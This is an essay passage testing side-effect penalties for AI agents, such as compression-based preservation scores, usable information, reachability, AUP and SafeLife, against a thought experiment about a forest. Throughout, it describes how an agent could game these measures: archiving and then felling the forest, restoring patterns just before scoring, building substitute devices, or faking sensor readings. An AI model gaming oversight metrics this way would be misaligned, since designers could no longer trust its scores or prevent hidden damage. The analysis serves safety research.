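In remarks quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Elon Musk expects a maximally curious AI to favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and adds that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. But the relevant comparison is with the most interesting thing an AI could build from the same matter. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that there will inevitably be far more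 interesting uses for our matter and energy. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the same site, similarly argues that an AI that values truth would have more efficient ways to produce truths than keeping humans happy, healthy and free.

"Inevitably" is too strong as a general claim. The argument fails if every substitute takes more resources than keeping the original. With a perfect measure, that may well be true for today's agents, since none of them could build anything as intricate as a forest. This protection weakens as agents become more capable, because substitutes need fewer resources while the forest still occupies the same land.

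The argument can also fail if the agent wants to learn from the forest. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* claims that an AI learns nothing new about the world from a simulation, because the simulation is built from patterns the AI already has. When a commenter suggests that people in servitude or a genetically engineered species might be better sources of novelty, the author replies that interference contaminates the data, much like training a language model on another model's output. That is a fair reason not to disturb something the agent is still studying, but it stops applying once the agent has learned what it wants to know.

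### Comparing the new state with the old

The natural repair is to score the new state by how much of the old one it preserves. One such score is the conditional complexity K(old | new), the number of bits that someone with the new record would still need to rebuild the old one. Another is mutual information, which Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, define for two strings as

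I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the complexity of the pair. This is the number of bits one saves by describing the two together.

Coin tosses now fail, because K(old | new) is the forest file's full 300,000 bits and the mutual information is 300,000 + 1,000,000 − 1,300,000 = 0. An equally structured substitute, such as another forest of the same kind, also fails. It might share the botanist's 40,000 bits of growth rules, but the other 260,000 bits in the original file describe accidents that happened only in the original forest.

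The order of the two records matters. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) points out that K(empty string | x) is small for every x, because deleting something takes hardly any instructions. If designers mistakenly penalized K(new | old) instead of K(old | new), the agent could clear the land with almost no penalty.

An encrypted copy still passes even with the terms in the right order, because K(old | new) is at most about 4,000 bits for the cipher's code, plus 256 if the key is missing. Bennett and his co-authors prove that the shortest programs for turning x into y and y into x can overlap almost completely. They explain that this is compatible with one-way functions only because their definitions ignore running time.

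The agent doesn't need encryption, because it can survey the forest, compress the survey, and then cut down the trees. The compressed survey takes up about 300,000 bits (37.5 kilobytes), less than most digital photographs. K(old | new) is then at most the length of the decompressor. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* describes an AI doing the same with humans, recording how our atoms used to be arranged "in some digital file".

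The archive omits everything the survey missed, such as the fungi in the soil. A test based on the forest's full physical state would expose this loss, but the designers have only the survey to compare with. A more detailed survey would make the archive larger without making the trees any safer.

A living forest may even score worse than its archive. Trees die and seedlings replace them, so a later survey contains less and less information about the first one. If half of the original accidents have left no trace after fifty years, K(old | new) is 130,000 bits for an untouched forest and close to zero for the archive. An agent penalized for each lost bit would have a reason to fell the forest before it changed.

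Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found a similar problem in simple grid worlds. Agents whose penalty was measured against the starting state took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this incentive but can create another. One agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

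### Usable information and the choice of reader

Limiting the reader's computing power deals with the encrypted copy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of prediction methods that a reader can use. Let H_V(Y) be the average number of bits the reader needs to encode Y with the best method in V, and H_V(Y | X) the same average when the reader can also see X. The usable information that X gives about Y is

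I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

This equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible method, but if V is smaller, computation can create usable information. Xu and his colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. The ciphertext has the same Shannon information about any topic as the plaintext, but it has almost no usable information for methods that process ordinary language until someone decrypts it.

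For the forest, X is what the agent leaves behind and Y is the old survey. Suppose the reader has a minute of computing time and knows the botanist's model. The reader needs 260,000 bits to describe the survey without seeing X, and almost none after seeing the intact forest, so the intact forest holds 260,000 bits of usable information about the survey. The 40,000 bits of growth rules don't count because the reader already has them. In the table, the agent encrypts each survey with a new key.

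| What the agent leaves | K(old \| new) in bits | Usable bits without the key | Usable bits with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intact forest | about 0 | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| Coin tosses | 300,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Another forest of the same kind | 260,000 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An encrypted copy | at most about 4,256 | about 0 | 260,000 |
| A compressed archive | at most the decompressor's length | 260,000 | 260,000 |

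The encrypted copy's score depends on who the reader is. If the designers are the reader, the agent has to give them the key. If the agent is the reader, it can lock everyone else out and keep the full score. In either case, the reader must also know how to use the key to decrypt the copy.

Using one key for every survey creates the same loophole as it does with epiplexity. If V contains every program that runs within a minute, one of them has the key built in, so the encrypted copies score 260,000 bits even for designers who have never seen the key.

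The score also depends on what the reader knows, and it can rise when the reader knows less. Someone who knows nothing about forests might need the full million bits to encode the survey, so the intact forest would give that reader a million usable bits instead of 260,000.

Like epiplexity, usable information is an average over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which can be negative if the reader would have predicted better by ignoring X. This version would let the designers score their one forest, and it would penalize a misleading record but not an accurate archive.

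An archive may score higher than the forest. A reader with a minute and a few cameras can't see the trees hidden behind others, but can look up their positions in the archive. The agent could therefore raise the score by replacing the forest with a well-organized list. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version, which counts only what one source adds to another. Given a complete archive, the living forest adds no information about the old survey, so this version would give the agent no reason to keep both.

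### Damage that someone could undo

AI safety researchers have studied a related problem in penalties for side effects, which are meant to keep an agent from damaging things its task doesn't mention. Krakovna and her colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. One simple penalty is 1 − R(current state; reference state).

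With γ = 1, only irreversible changes are penalized, so an agent that could regrow the forest from its archive could cut it down without penalty, even if it never planted a tree. A smaller γ also penalizes the time that recovery would take. If regrowth takes 100 years and γ is 0.99 per year, R is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and the penalty is 0.63. This is an improvement, but the penalty would be only 0.10 for an agent that found a way to regrow the forest in ten years.

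This penalty also reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. Relative reachability, the paper's alternative, averages the loss of reachability over all possible states. Destroying more then usually increases the penalty, though the agent's ability to rebuild still reduces it.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a broader penalty called attainable utility preservation, or AUP:

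penalty = (λ / n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn for an auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of such goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that the penalty is small for easily reversible actions. This is sensible for moving a chair, but it also favours an agent that destroys things it could quickly rebuild. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ during use to limit the rate of violations. The designers would still need a scoring function that treats felling a forest and keeping only its archive as a loss.

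Two papers from November 2026 examine recovery by software agents, although neither proposes a reward penalty. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify agents' actions by how fully someone could undo them. Exact restoration requires a complete record of the earlier state, the power to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. They note that an audit log may meet only the first condition. The archive of a forest has much the same limits, since it doesn't give anyone the power to restore the trees, and the animals that lived there have already felt the change.

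They also show that restoring an old state can itself do damage. In their tests, an agent edited a file, and then another user edited it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other user's work. Rebuilding a forest from a fifty-year-old survey would likewise displace whatever had grown since.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured how often agents repair damage. They restored software environments to the moment after an agent's mistake and let 12 models continue from there. The best model completed 16 percent of recoveries without help and 27 percent with repair instructions. The researchers had demonstrated fixes for 57 of the 129 mistakes, but no model corrected 12 of those 57. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the task left the mistake in place. These failures concern ability more than motive, but a penalty that excuses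 recoverable damage relies on agents being both able and motivated to repair it.

### Testing whether the forest still works

An archive preserves what the forest was like, but it can't do what the forest does. Designers could therefore test the place itself. They might pour water on a slope and measure how much reaches the stream within an hour, or fell one tree and count the seedlings in the gap two years later. A simple score would be the average, over all such interventions, of

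distance(responses of the old forest, responses of what is there now).

Because the responses vary by chance, the test compares probability distributions, and the designers would have to estimate the old forest's distribution from earlier tests. Wood chips, shuffled blocks and a disk on cleared land would all fail, regardless of who held the key. A forest can still pass after natural change, because it can lose many trees and respond to rain in the same way.

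Turner and his co-authors scored their agents with a simpler test of this kind in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The score compares the living green cells at the end of a run with those that would have been there without the agent. It is zero if the agent never disturbs the green cells, and disturbing one pattern typically adds 4.

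In a task where new cells appeared at random, the AUP agent caused 39 percent as many side effects as an agent trained only on the task, and earned 11 percent more reward. In another task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. An agent penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value did better in some static worlds, but usually earned no reward in the task where new cells appeared.

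None of these agents received the green-cell score as a reward, so the experiments don't show how easily it can be faked. One obvious weakness is that the score is calculated only at the end of the run. An agent could destroy a pattern, use the space, and rebuild the pattern before then. The copy would be perfect in the Game of Life, though a real forest could not be restored so quickly. Repeated tests at unpredictable times would make this kind of faking harder.

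SafeLife also assumes a good deal about the world. The simulator can calculate what would have happened without the agent, which nobody can do for a forest. Its designers also decided in advance that green cells matter. In a forest, someone has to choose which functions matter, and an agent that knows the list can build a device for each: a buried tank to slow the water, nest boxes for the birds, a machine that plants seedlings. If the agent controls the sensors that report the results, it can skip the devices and use the botanist's model to generate plausible readings.

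Inspectors could instead choose their tests on the spot from a very large set. A substitute would then have to respond like a forest to nearly any test, and making any such substitute might take more resources than leaving the trees alone. In that case, the interchangeability argument fails. But testing could itself damage the forest if inspectors felled a tree for every measurement.

Another forest of the same kind could still pass, unless the tests also check that the original parts perform the forest's functions. Genetic samples and maps of individual trees would help, but the designers have to decide which parts count, a judgement much like weighting data by importance. If they count individual trees, an oak that dies of old age is a loss, so the agent has a reason to prolong its life artificially. If they count species, the agent can fell every old oak and plant a young one in its place,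 as long as the slope still holds its water.
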